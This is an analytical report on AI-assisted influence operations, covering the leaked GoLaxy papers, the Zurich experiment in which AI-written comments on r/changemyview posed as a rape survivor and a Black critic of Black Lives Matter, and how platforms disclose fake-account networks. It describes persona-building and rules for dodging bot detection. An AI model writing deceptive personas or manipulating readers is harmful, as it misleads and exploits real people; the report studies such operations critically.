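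The scripts differ on how far the work had progressed. In one, the speaker says that government bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, had already deployed some of GoPro's technology, and that the system had produced "certain political effects". In the other, the speaker says the team has no state project or funding for the work yet and has taken only the first step of a long march. The Times quoted the first script's boast, which on its own makes the system seem much further along than the other script does.

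A plan for 2021 supports the more modest version. The team meant to settle the system's basic form by the end of that year and identify its core users in 2022 and 2023. If the product had already been in full use at the spy agency, the team would presumably have known its core users. But the first speaker claimed only that some of the technology was in use, so the agency could have been using the monitoring tools while the rest was unfinished.

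One research proposal argues for "smart propaganda" on the grounds that China's rivals already have it. It cites projects funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, including one on how stories affect the brain. It also says that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, played an important role in Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, but the company was founded years later. The proposal treats American research projects as signs of a working weapon, and some American readers later treated the system it proposed the same way.

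### A shortage of accounts

The team had the most trouble with the last step. In the more modest speech, the speaker says that raising bots at scale takes a lot of money and technical work because foreign platforms police accounts strictly. The team had "several hundred" bots.

This admission is less reliable than it looks, because the speaker was asking the Academy's leaders for more resources and had a reason to make the problem sound difficult and expensive. But other papers support it. The 2021 plan divides 23 people among five areas of work. Four areas have four to six people each, while account-raising has one and is marked as still in development.

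A page of rules dated 23 November 2020 is even better evidence, since nobody would write it to impress a superior. After an account posted, the software had to wait ten minutes before using it again. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses. Several accounts could post the same message at once, which is the kind of behaviour that detectors trained on Twitter's archive look for. The rules suggest that somebody was building or running working software, but they don't show whether it was posting propaganda or only being tested.

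Later papers describe a more careful approach. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, which found that account-raising remained a bottleneck. In response, GoLaxy gave each cluster of accounts its own operator and device, along with foreign phone numbers and proxy internet addresses. One set of slides in the archive describes different routines for new accounts, old accounts and those just released from a platform's security restrictions. Each invented person had a nationality and a matching time zone, interests and political views. These measures make accounts harder to detect, but they greatly reduce what automation saves, because every extra persona needs a device and an operator.

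Doublethink Lab could confidently tie only four social media accounts to the firm. Two of them had been followed or befriended by GoLaxy engineers whose names and photographs appear elsewhere in the documents. Four is a minimum, because platforms may have removed other accounts long before anyone looked, and well-disguised accounts would have no visible links to the engineers. It is still far fewer than several hundred, and it is the only public count that doesn't depend on the company's own figures.

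### Capability, plan and deployment

A sales pitch is meant to show buyers what a product can do, whether or not the product is finished. The claims in the papers fall into three groups: capabilities the team says its system has, plans for what the team intends to do, and deployments the team says it or a client has carried out.

| Claim | Kind | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system monitors 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong | Capability | A technical note describes a database of more than 170,000 accounts that probably belong there |
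| It controls several hundred bot accounts | Capability | Doublethink Lab tied four accounts to the firm |
| It will use at least 100 virtual characters to talk to Taiwanese people | Plan | Press reports disagree about whether the firm had created them |
| It will have a dashboard for the American election | Plan | A specification from March 2024 leaves some parts of the wider system undecided |
| An "online army" should counter attacks on Taiwan's opposition | Plan | The advice appears in a finished report, which doesn't name who should act on it |
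| Chinese security bodies use parts of GoPro | Deployment | Former American officials say spy agencies had confirmed partnerships with Chinese intelligence |
| Fake Facebook accounts spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy | Deployment | GoLaxy denies building a bot network |

The first claim holds up well. The technical note describes the same kind of database in much drier language and gives the internal network addresses where colleagues could try it. It also says the team inferred which accounts were in Hong Kong, a caveat missing from the speeches. The Times reports that GoLaxy then pushed out messages playing down opposition to the security law. Neither script cites a post or account that did this.

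Secondhand accounts can easily present a plan as a deployment, as with GoLaxy's 100 virtual characters. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the firm had created at least 100, to speak Mandarin, English and Hoklo (commonly known as Taiwanese). The Online Citizen, drawing on the same analysis, describes them as part of a project outlined in the documents. "At least 100" sounds like a target in a project specification, since a team reporting finished work would probably give the exact number. A related project, to sort the people in 50,000 news articles by their attitude to China, has similar "at least" figures.

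The Taiwan report is a finished product. It covers the last week of November 2023, about six weeks before the presidential election won by the ruling party's candidate, William Lai, and analyses each camp's arguments in detail. Its closing advice includes mobilising an "online army" against the ruling party's claim that the main opposition party was selling Taiwan out. That suggests its unnamed readers had such an army or could call on one. But an analyst could have written the report without GoPro, and nothing in it shows that anyone followed the advice.

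Confirming a deployment takes evidence that doesn't come from the seller, such as an account, a post or a customer's record of what it received. In the Zhanggong study, that evidence was the public posts. *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a small example from a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. A post there was published with part of an AI prompt still in it. The prompt was for a Traditional Chinese version of no more than 500 words for Taiwanese readers. The line disappeared within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history.

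That line is better evidence that somebody used AI to write for Taiwanese readers than anything in GoPro's pitch, but it is much weaker evidence of who was paying or what they wanted. Ideally, an investigator would have both kinds of evidence, such as a contractor's plan and the published posts that match it.

### Was GoPro operational?

Goldstein and Benson treat the papers as proof that GoLaxy has used AI-driven propaganda. In a guest essay for The New York Times, they called such propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". The introduction to their archive says that GoLaxy "deploys" it at scale, and Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) refers to a "campaign".

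The Times's own reporters were more cautious. They wrote that GoLaxy had carried out campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that the documents didn't make clear whether it had used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically. They also couldn't tell how effective the campaigns had been or whether the technology could do everything GoLaxy promised. These findings are compatible, because a company can run fake accounts by hand while advertising an automated system. The public evidence supports calling some of GoLaxy's monitoring "operational", and possibly its fake accounts, but not the automated system as a whole.

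The evidence for the United States is even weaker. Former American officials told the Times that spy agencies had watched GoLaxy for signs of interference and seen no evidence that it ran influence operations there. As described in the specification, the dashboard for the 2024 election would only have collected information. Its planned sources included ABC News and betting sites, and one panel was to show the order in which foreign leaders congratulated the winner.

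Some coverage described GoLaxy using an AI model before its release. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported that the company had built personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and had allegedly used them against opponents of the Hong Kong law and before Taiwan's election. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after the election and more than four years after the law. The Times traced the DeepSeek connection to GoLaxy's website, where the company said its public platform had begun using the model. The coverage had combined this 2025 announcement with events from 2020 and 2024.

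GoLaxy told the Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, and was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation. The last claim is at best misleading. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) found in corporate records that government entities own almost a third of the company. Its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker. GoLaxy's customers include the Communist Party's internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai, and "A Unit", a name that Chinese military and intelligence buyers often use to hide their identity. After the Times contacted it, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website.

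This makes the rest of the denial less credible, but doesn't show that it is false. A company could delete those pages because it had run covert campaigns, or because a newspaper was about to make its ordinary government contracts look sinister. Similarly, a client list in the papers, which includes a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, may show who paid GoLaxy, but not whether they were buying fake accounts or a news-monitoring service.

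### 117 members or the 117th Congress

The widely repeated figure of 117 members of Congress profiled by GoLaxy may be a misreading of "117th Congress." According to the Times, GoLaxy claimed to have assembled profiles of 117 "current and former" members. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports at least 117 "sitting" lawmakers, and The Record reports at least 117 Republican lawmakers. But The Online Citizen reports data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023.

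The two claims have different implications. Congress has 535 voting members, so 117 would be just over a fifth of them. A list of 117 people, all Republicans, would suggest that somebody chose them, perhaps as targets, whereas a complete list would suggest that somebody imported a directory, as any company building a database on American politics might do.

The reported figure of 117 members of Congress may be a misreading of "members of the 117th Congress", which looks very similar in Chinese. The other totals the press has reported for Americans are round numbers, such as 2,000 public figures and 5,000 journalists, and it would be quite a coincidence if the one exact figure matched the number of a recent Congress. The phrase "current and former" also fits this reading, as some members of the 117th Congress had left by 2025. The figure doesn't appear in the archive's searchable text, so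 the answer must be in the pages that are images.

The main evidence against the "117th Congress" reading is that the Times reviewed the documents and that Benson reads Chinese. The Times also noted that every representative named in the papers was a Republican, whereas a full list would include Democrats. But an example page might show only part of the list, and the Times thought GoLaxy had likely collected data on Democrats too. The papers might also contain both figures, in different databases. The 117th Congress still seems the likelier reading, but a Chinese speaker could quickly settle the question by looking at the right page.

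The best argument for an open archive is that it lets other researchers check the documents themselves. In late August 2025, Axios repeated the figure of 117 members of Congress but reported that it couldn't independently verify the documents because they were not yet public. Once Vanderbilt had released them, Doublethink Lab could interpret them itself and look for the fake accounts.

An open archive can also correct smaller errors. Both Taiwanese accounts of the weekly report mention 634,448 items or records of online content, but in the report itself, only 94,791 of these are posts. The other 85% or so are interactions, which include likes, comments, shares and even views.

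Researchers who examined the Social Design Agency's files could check each file's creation date. Vanderbilt published the GoLaxy papers as a single PDF, so readers can't easily do the same, which matters because most of the pages are undated. Releasing the original files, with employees' personal details removed, would help to establish which claims came first and whether the plans were ever carried out.

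### Other Chinese contractors

The papers come from one company, and it is hard to tell from them alone whether that company was exceptional. In *Outsourcing Influence*, an essay for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) examined them alongside company websites, media reports and the procurement records that Chinese authorities publish for some of their purchases. She concluded that GoLaxy is one of many firms in a large industry that exists mainly to help officials manage opinion inside China.

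A government directive in 2016 made public bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to online outrage. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices began buying software to warn them of such outrage. No single supplier dominates the market. GoLaxy was already selling such a system in 2009, using the 2008 scandal over contaminated milk powder as its example. More authorities now want their suppliers to cover foreign platforms too, and to be able to control thousands of fake accounts. Some small cities with little contact abroad want this because a local scandal can spread first among Chinese people overseas.

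The products for posting comments seem less automated than GoPro's pitch suggests. "Army Dog", from another Beijing company, lets a manager give human commenters tasks and talking points and track what they post. A rival product's three main functions are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Ohlberg judges that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing. This fits the reports OpenAI found on "cyber special operations", which described the use of hundreds of people as well as AI models.

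Ohlberg expects AI to matter most abroad, because these firms have few staff with good foreign languages. A model can write in Cantonese or English for a company that can't hire enough people who can. But the company still needs accounts to post from, and she found signs in the papers that GoLaxy had struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and had limited funding.

Unlike a pitch, procurement records come from the buyer, so they can show that a city paid for a commenting system, though not that the city used it or that anyone read the comments. A large number of contracts also helps show whether there is a market for such tools, which no single leak can do. The contracts don't show how much of that market involves covert work on foreign platforms, because "public opinion services" could cover anything from press cuttings to fake accounts.

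Leaks from other contractors can contain better evidence that their tools were used. Michigan Public's *Leaked document trove shows a Chinese hacking scheme focused on harassing dissidents* (2024) describes more than 500 documents from a Chinese hacking company. Like GoLaxy's documents, they included marketing materials, but they also included lists of targets that revealed victims from at least 14 governments. Hacking is also easier to confirm, because victims can check their own networks for a break-in, while someone who argued with a fake account in Hong Kong in 2020 has probably forgotten it.

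The biggest gap is in the evidence about military and intelligence units, the customers who would matter most. They typically don't publish detailed procurement records, so researchers can learn far more about a hospital's monitoring software than about anything a psychological operations unit has bought. The public evidence about these units consists largely of contractors' claims about their own clients.

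## The r/changemyview archive

The GoLaxy papers describe plans to sway real people but don't record how anyone responded. The fullest public record of responses comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. This was an unauthorised academic experiment rather than a state or company campaign, and the comments didn't promote any one cause. But the researchers used fake accounts to pose as ordinary users, invented life stories and tailored replies to the reader, as a real operator might.

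The record is unusual because, by custom, when a comment changes a poster's view, the poster replies with a "delta" (Δ, the mathematical symbol for change). Twitter's archive has no such sign of persuasion. The forum's users were also reading by choice, unlike the respondents in survey experiments.

The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told members on 26 April, in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The post named 13 accounts that were still active, and the moderators left the comments up so members could read them in context. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the comments. An account called flippitjiBBer claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and genevievestrome wrote against the Black Lives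 Matter movement "as a Black man".

### How the researchers produced a comment

According to the draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the experiment, balancing the groups by topic and readability.

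In the generic version, a mix of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the community version, the researchers used a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

For every post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them had checked each comment for harmful content.

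They commented on 1,061 posts in four months. After dropping posts that had since been deleted, they had 478 left to analyse.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval | Share of regular users it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| Humans | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

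Regular users are those who had posted at least 30 comments in the forum in the year before the experiment. The personalised comments also outperformed 98.2% of "experts", regular users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers wrote that this came close to levels of persuasiveness that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

The comparison among the three AI versions is the sounder part of the study because posts were assigned to them at random. Personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, but with about 160 posts per group, a gap that small could easily be luck. The true difference could be anywhere from about seven points in favour of generic comments to about nine points in favour of personalised ones. Guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics from their old posts, the most invasive part of the experiment, therefore had no detectable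 effect.

The community version's poor result is harder to interpret because it differed from the others in both its training and its use of only GPT-4o. Either difference could explain why it did half as well.

### The comparison with human commenters

The researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters, so the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive depends on how they chose the human baseline.

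Two of their choices favoured the humans. They counted only direct replies to the post, which under the forum's rules must challenge the poster's view. Counting every comment would have lowered the human rate, because many comments deeper in a thread aren't trying to persuade the poster. (*ARGUS* (2026), one source for the older figures, gives 11,643 deltas for about 1.02 million comments between 2013 and 2015, or 1.1%.) They also credited a human comment with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion beneath it, even to someone else.

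A third choice may have favoured the AI considerably. The AI accounts generally commented once per post, so every post counted equally towards their average. The human rate appears to pool all direct replies, so the busiest posts count most. Suppose one post gets 5 human replies and another gets 95, and each poster awards one delta. The pooled human rate is 2 deltas in 100 replies, or 2%. But a random reply to the first post has a 20% chance of having earned the delta, and a random reply to the second has about a 1% chance, which averages out at 10.5%. A commenter of average skill who wrote once under each post would therefore seem about five times as persuasive as everybody else.

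We don't know how much of the real gap arose this way. The researchers checked that their result held after accounting for how soon a comment appeared, which addresses part of the problem because early comments face less competition. They don't report adjusting for the number of competing comments. Comparing the AI comments with individual users helps only partly, since a regular user who likes busy threads has the same disadvantage as the pooled average. The best test would compare each AI comment with the human replies to the same post.

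The researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because they were deleted after the AI had commented. This would inflate the success rate if people who had changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up.

Deletion alone can't explain the AI's advantage, unless it affected the human baseline very differently. If the three groups were about the same size, the rates in the table amount to roughly 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Even if the AI had won nothing on the deleted posts, it would have had 70 deltas on 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a higher total, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. If all 137 were on the 1,061 posts, one to a post, the rate would be 12.9%. The researchers don't explain whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human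 baseline, or whether it included the news-related posts they had kept the AI away from.

### Bots among the posters and voters

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, criticise the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. They suggest that, because Reddit has so much AI-generated content, the researchers may have been testing whether language models can persuade other language models.

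If some posters were bots that awarded deltas freely, they would have awarded them to human commenters too. This would inflate both rates, but it would change the ratio between them only if the bots preferred AI-written arguments. They might, since a model may favour text that resembles its own, but there is no evidence of that here.

Other people's undisclosed AI comments would have the opposite effect, because they would count as human in the baseline. If AI comments do win more deltas, this would raise the baseline and make the gap look too small. Researchers who need to be sure that people wrote the comments use older data. For instance, *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses a collection of more than a million comments from before 2016.

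Votes are the hardest to check because only Reddit can see who voted for what. Comments with more upvotes tend to appear higher in a thread, so a few fake accounts could get a comment in front of the poster by voting for one another. Nothing suggests that the Zurich accounts did this, but real operations have. Graphika's *UK Trade Leaks & Secondary Infektion* describes 13 Reddit accounts, created on the same day, that seem to have existed only to upvote posts sharing leaked British trade documents.

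### What a delta measures

*Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes deltas given for full reversals, in which a poster abandons the original view, from those given for modifications and for concessions that a commenter made a good point. Each counts as one delta. In an example from the Zurich draft, somebody who wanted higher pay for teachers of in-demand subjects gave one to a commenter who raised factors they hadn't considered. That is a fair use of a delta, but it doesn't show that the person changed sides.

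Nobody followed up with the posters weeks later, so a brief change of view counts the same as a lasting one. Deltas are also public, in a forum meant for changing views, and some posters may award one to end an argument politely. These problems affect human and AI comments alike, so they matter less for the comparison than for the absolute figures. An 18% rate doesn't mean that 18% of people would change their minds about a policy after reading a bot's comment.

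The posters had also asked strangers to argue with them, and the comments opposed whatever each poster thought, whereas an operator usually wants to push people who haven't asked for an argument towards a view chosen beforehand. A delta records only the poster's reaction. The moderators couldn't say how many other people had read the comments, and those readers left no comparable sign of whether they were persuaded.

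Even with these limits, the deltas are better evidence of effect than view counts or a Breakout Scale rating.

### What the comments contained

After the disclosure, Reddit authorised the moderators to release an archive of the AI-written comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, using another language model, Llama 3.3, to label each comment for the identities it mentioned, the kinds of authority it claimed and the mental shortcuts it seemed to exploit.

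About 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or nationality, and 46% referred to the identity of the person addressed. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model can't have had. Three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Disagreement appeared in 93% of comments and some form of agreement in 73%, so many conceded a point before disputing the rest.

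Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of human comments on the same forum, in which most comments claimed no authority and those that did relied mostly on personal experience. They acknowledge that a comparison with human comments from the same threads is still needed. Different posts and a different labelling process could account for some of the contrast.

The labels for mental shortcuts need more caution. Two people checked 400 of the model's labels and agreed with about 95% of them, but the team had already used the same 400 to improve its instructions to the model, so Jaidka and Ahmed treat that figure as an upper bound on accuracy. They also describe confirmation bias, the dismissal of evidence against one's own view, as especially common in the comments. By their count it appeared in 24% of them, making it less common than four of the other seven shortcuts they looked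 for.

The analysis covers the text and not the deltas, so it shows which tactics the models used but not which worked. An honest human commenter can't claim to be a trauma counsellor in one thread and a Black critic of Black Lives Matter in another. If the comments with invented life stories won most of the deltas, the AI's advantage came largely from lying, which people can also do. If the comments without them did just as well, the advantage came from the arguments.

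Outsiders can attempt that comparison only by going back to the threads, because posters award deltas in their own replies and the archive contains only the AI's comments. They can't repeat the main analysis because the archive doesn't record which version of the experiment or which model produced each comment. The archive has about 250 fewer comments than the total The Decoder reported. Its comments come from 1,515 threads in five forums, while the draft covers 1,061 posts in one. Some archived comments may therefore fall outside the study, and the archive doesn't mark any that do.

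### What moderators can and can't see

Moderators know what is normal in their own forum. Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* is a podcast interview with Logan MacGregor, who became a moderator shortly before the researchers came forward. As an ordinary member, he had noticed one of the accounts in threads he read and concluded that it was a bot. He suspected a foreign government was behind it, but the comments made no sense as propaganda, and he didn't report the account. Members can make that sort of judgement by following the arguments, but an AI company can't do so from prompts alone.

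His account also weakens one of the researchers' claims. They wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and took this as a sign that AI botnets could blend into online communities. But at least one user had noticed and kept quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they assured members that discussing the fake accounts under that post wouldn't break the forum's Rule 3. If members normally risked breaking a rule by calling somebody a bot, the lack of public accusations is little evidence of what they suspected.

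Moderators are volunteers and don't have the IP addresses, voting records or detailed activity logs that Reddit holds. MacGregor put the traffic at tens of thousands of comments a day. Even at 10,000 a day, only about one comment in 700 over four months would have come from the experiment.

The moderators learned of the experiment because the people running it told them and sent them a list of accounts, which a state operator wouldn't do. The moderators could see that the comments from those accounts looked AI-generated, but they couldn't confirm that the list was complete.

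The researchers' confession revealed the total number of accounts in the operation, which takedown archives don't. According to Alpert and Adams, the researchers disclosed 34 accounts, of which Reddit had removed 21, or about 62%. (MacGregor remembered about 31 accounts, and said that Reddit's filters had hidden many of them before their comments appeared.) But Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company hadn't known about the experiment until it was over. Reddit removed most of the accounts without recognising that they belonged together, and if the researchers had stayed silent, the operation would never have entered any public record. One experiment can't establish a general detection rate, and these accounts may have been clumsier or more careful than a professional's.

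### The unpublished paper

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication. An ethics commission replied that it couldn't stop the researchers from publishing. It had issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

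Within days of the moderators' announcement, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports this decision, and that Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers also apologised. The ethics committee had advised them beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

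The draft remained available after the decision because Retraction Watch had saved a copy before the researchers closed public access to it. The claim that AI is up to six times as persuasive as people therefore still circulates without the data needed to check it. Those data would include the guessed profiles, the assignment of posts to versions and the 15 rejected replies for every post. In May 2025 MacGregor was still asking whether the researchers would delete their data completely.

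Jaidka and Ahmed have put the archived comments online with their dataset, where anyone can download them. Researchers who want human comments for comparison can use older public collections, and one of the moderators told Retraction Watch that the team is happy to provide data to people who approach it first.

### Reddit's preserved accounts

Reddit had disclosed covert accounts before. On 10 April 2018 it listed 944 accounts that it suspected of belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency and left their histories visible. According to SecureWorld, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that this would let moderators, investigators and ordinary users see what the accounts had done, and that Reddit would eventually remove them. Reddit has made few such disclosures, but this one let outsiders read the whole conversation around each comment, which Twitter's files did not.

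DFRLab analysed the accounts within two days. It found that 662 had zero karma (Reddit's score for how users vote on an account's contributions) and only 13 had more than 10,000. The highest-scoring account, u/rubinjer, reached 99,493 with pro-Trump memes. The Zurich accounts together collected a little over 10,000 in four months. Karma measures popularity rather than persuasion, though, and an account can earn it with a joke that readers already agree with.

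Because the names were public, people could also see Reddit's mistakes. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) describes a Russian digital artist with three accounts on the list, who had posted about a video game and growing roses. Another listed account belonged to Robby Delaware, an American living in Georgia who had alerted Twitter to one of the agency's hoaxes in 2014. Within a week Reddit had removed all four accounts from the list and unbanned them.

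The mistake still spread to Twitter. Global Voices found 106 Twitter accounts with the same usernames as accounts on Reddit's list, and Twitter later restricted nearly all of them, apparently with little checking. One belonged to a marketing specialist in Brazil. Publishing the usernames got innocent people cleared quickly, but it had also exposed them, a risk Twitter had limited by masking names.

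Detectors trained on the listed accounts can be biased against native Russian speakers. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2019), in *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns*, trained a model to tell sentences by the listed accounts from sentences by random Reddit users. It wrongly flagged 64% of English sentences by native Russian speakers, against 39% of those by native English speakers. Replacing names such as "Trump" and "Bitcoin" with neutral labels cut these rates to 44% and 36%, so part of the bias came from the topics the agency had favoured, but some remained.

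In 2019, Reddit again left accounts visible after linking them to the leaked trade documents. Graphika found that 38 of these accounts had no connection with the leak or with any forgery researchers already knew about, and through them it found many more false stories by the same operation. An archive limited to the posts that had prompted the investigation would have missed these 38 accounts.

### Reusing a moderator archive

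The posters in r/changemyview never agreed to take part in the experiment and can't withdraw now. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't seek ethics board approval for their later study because the comments came from machines and contained no personal information.

The first half of that reasoning is right, but the second is doubtful. An AI wrote each comment for a particular person, and nearly half the comments refer to some aspect of that person's identity. Some comments may reflect guesses about ethnicity or politics drawn from years of a person's posts. The comments users published are easy to search for, so a reader could often find the thread and the username of the person the AI was describing.

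The more valuable parts of the archive are also harder to use ethically. Studying outcomes requires the posters' own replies, which are data from human subjects. A person who deleted a post after learning that they had confided in an AI posing as a rape survivor would presumably not want a researcher to restore the exchange. But leaving out deleted posts brings back the selection bias that weakens the original study.

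Others had compiled profiles of the forum's members before the Zurich team did. *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020), an openly available dataset, contains members' past posts and personal characteristics derived from them. Its makers collected existing data and didn't deceive anyone, and the moderators care about that distinction. They objected far less to OpenAI than to the Zurich team, because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum and paid testers to judge the results outside it.

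The moderators opposed publication partly because it would reward the researchers and encourage others to treat the forum as a testing ground. That argument applies much less to later studies of the archive, which other researchers conducted using data the moderators chose to release. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk. Still, the moderators could speak only for the forum, and members might reasonably disagree about what should happen to their own conversations. MacGregor wasn't sure anyone could notify all the users who had argued with the accounts, let alone ask their permission.

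## How labs and platforms could share data better

The moderators of r/changemyview could release an archive of the Zurich experiment because the researchers had voluntarily given them a list of accounts. State operators don't do that, so for most operations the public depends on companies, each of which holds only part of the record. An AI company has the prompts, while a platform has the accounts, their login records and a log of who saw their posts. Companies already share some of this data.

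### Meta's reports and indicator files

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported on influence operations since 2017. For each network, its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives the number of accounts removed, how many people followed them, what the operators spent on adverts, where they worked and whom they targeted. For example, a Russian network aimed at Hungarian voters had six Facebook accounts, four Pages and about 15,200 followers, and spent $1,400 on adverts. The report includes a few sample images but not the posts.

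Meta also publishes indicators, which are web addresses and similar traces that others can use to recognise an operation. Its *Threat Research Indicators*, a public collection that anyone may reuse, had 22 entries by the August 2026 report. The files are most useful to people who have data from another platform and want to search it for the same websites. Meta warns that sharing a listed link isn't enough to tie an account to a campaign, since ordinary people share these links too.

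The Influence Operations Research Archive is a secure store of posts that were public before Meta removed them. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that only vetted outside researchers can use it. It is the closest thing to Twitter's discontinued archive, but readers can't download the files to check a finding.

Meta's reports have also become less frequent. Meta (2026) lists monthly reports until early 2022, then quarterly ones, and half-yearly ones in 2026. The report labelled "second half" of 2026 came out in August and mostly covers the first half of the year, so anyone who dates the indicator files by their labels will date them about six months too late.

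To study trends, somebody has to extract the cases from all these documents. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* does this for 71 reports and counts 214 operations up to the end of 2025. Meta's *Security* page gives a total of "more than 200", but that includes cyber espionage and networks that harass people, so the two figures can't be used to check each other.

In August, Meta wrote that every influence network in the report had used some identifiable form of generative AI, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. Meta chose which networks to describe, and it doesn't say how many others it removed or whether they used AI. It also concluded that detection based on behaviour still works, because it had found these networks through behavioural and technical signals. But a network that escaped such signals couldn't have been in the report. Meta found at least one of the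 networks in the report only after OpenAI sent it information.

### Tips between companies

That network ran the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank OpenAI had found through ChatGPT. Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages. They had only a few hundred followers, but the operators had spent about $6,400 on adverts, partly in Guatemalan quetzales. Meta also found Instagram accounts for invented analysts who spoke to the camera in AI-generated videos. OpenAI's report did not mention the advertising, which a company that sees only prompts would have trouble finding.

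A few months earlier, Meta had found Facebook Pages posing as local news outlets in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. It passed its findings to OpenAI, which traced some of the content to a ChatGPT user probably based in Russia. One of the user's articles argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI therefore named the case "No Bell". The two companies' accounts of the operation differ a great deal.

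| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages | One ChatGPT account |
| Audience on Facebook | About 30,000 followers in all | About 3,000 for one Page, almost none for three others |
| Money | About $7,000 on adverts | Nothing reported |
| Planning | Nothing reported | Instructions in Russian, which the user attributed to a manager |
| Articles | Opinion pieces under false or invented names on real news sites | Pieces by the non-existent "Dr Manuel Godsin" |

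Someone who read only OpenAI's report would put the operation's Facebook following at about a tenth of its real size. Meta's report doesn't mention that a manager was editing the articles. The reports also use different names for the case, which Meta lists only as a Russian network, but readers can match them because Meta mentions OpenAI's investigation.

Other tips are harder to track. Meta traced one network to the Pakistani military's public relations wing after hearing from an unnamed "industry peer". Meta says it shares leads on influence operations "when appropriate". Companies share child safety data more formally, through a programme called Lantern whose members exchange web addresses and account details. Meta alone gave it more than 5,500 addresses in about a year. The difference may be partly because it is much easier to decide that a website sells fake nude images than that a news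 site is a front for a foreign government.

### Access under European law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers who study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, access to data. Paragraph 12 covers publicly accessible data, which most platforms provide through a research API.

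*Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested how complete the data from the platforms' official research tools is. The researchers set up two fake accounts that mostly engaged with political content, one on TikTok during the 2024 American election campaign and one on Instagram before the 2025 German election. Software recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts, more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours of swiping. The researchers then requested the same posts through the official tools.

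Researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. For those posts, the tools supplied 17% of the data fields that TikTok had sent to the user's browser and 42% of Instagram's. The missing posts matter more than the missing fields, many of which may be of no interest to anyone outside the companies. One of Meta's filters excludes accounts below a minimum size, and new fake accounts are usually small, so an operation would tend to enter the research data only once it had built a following.

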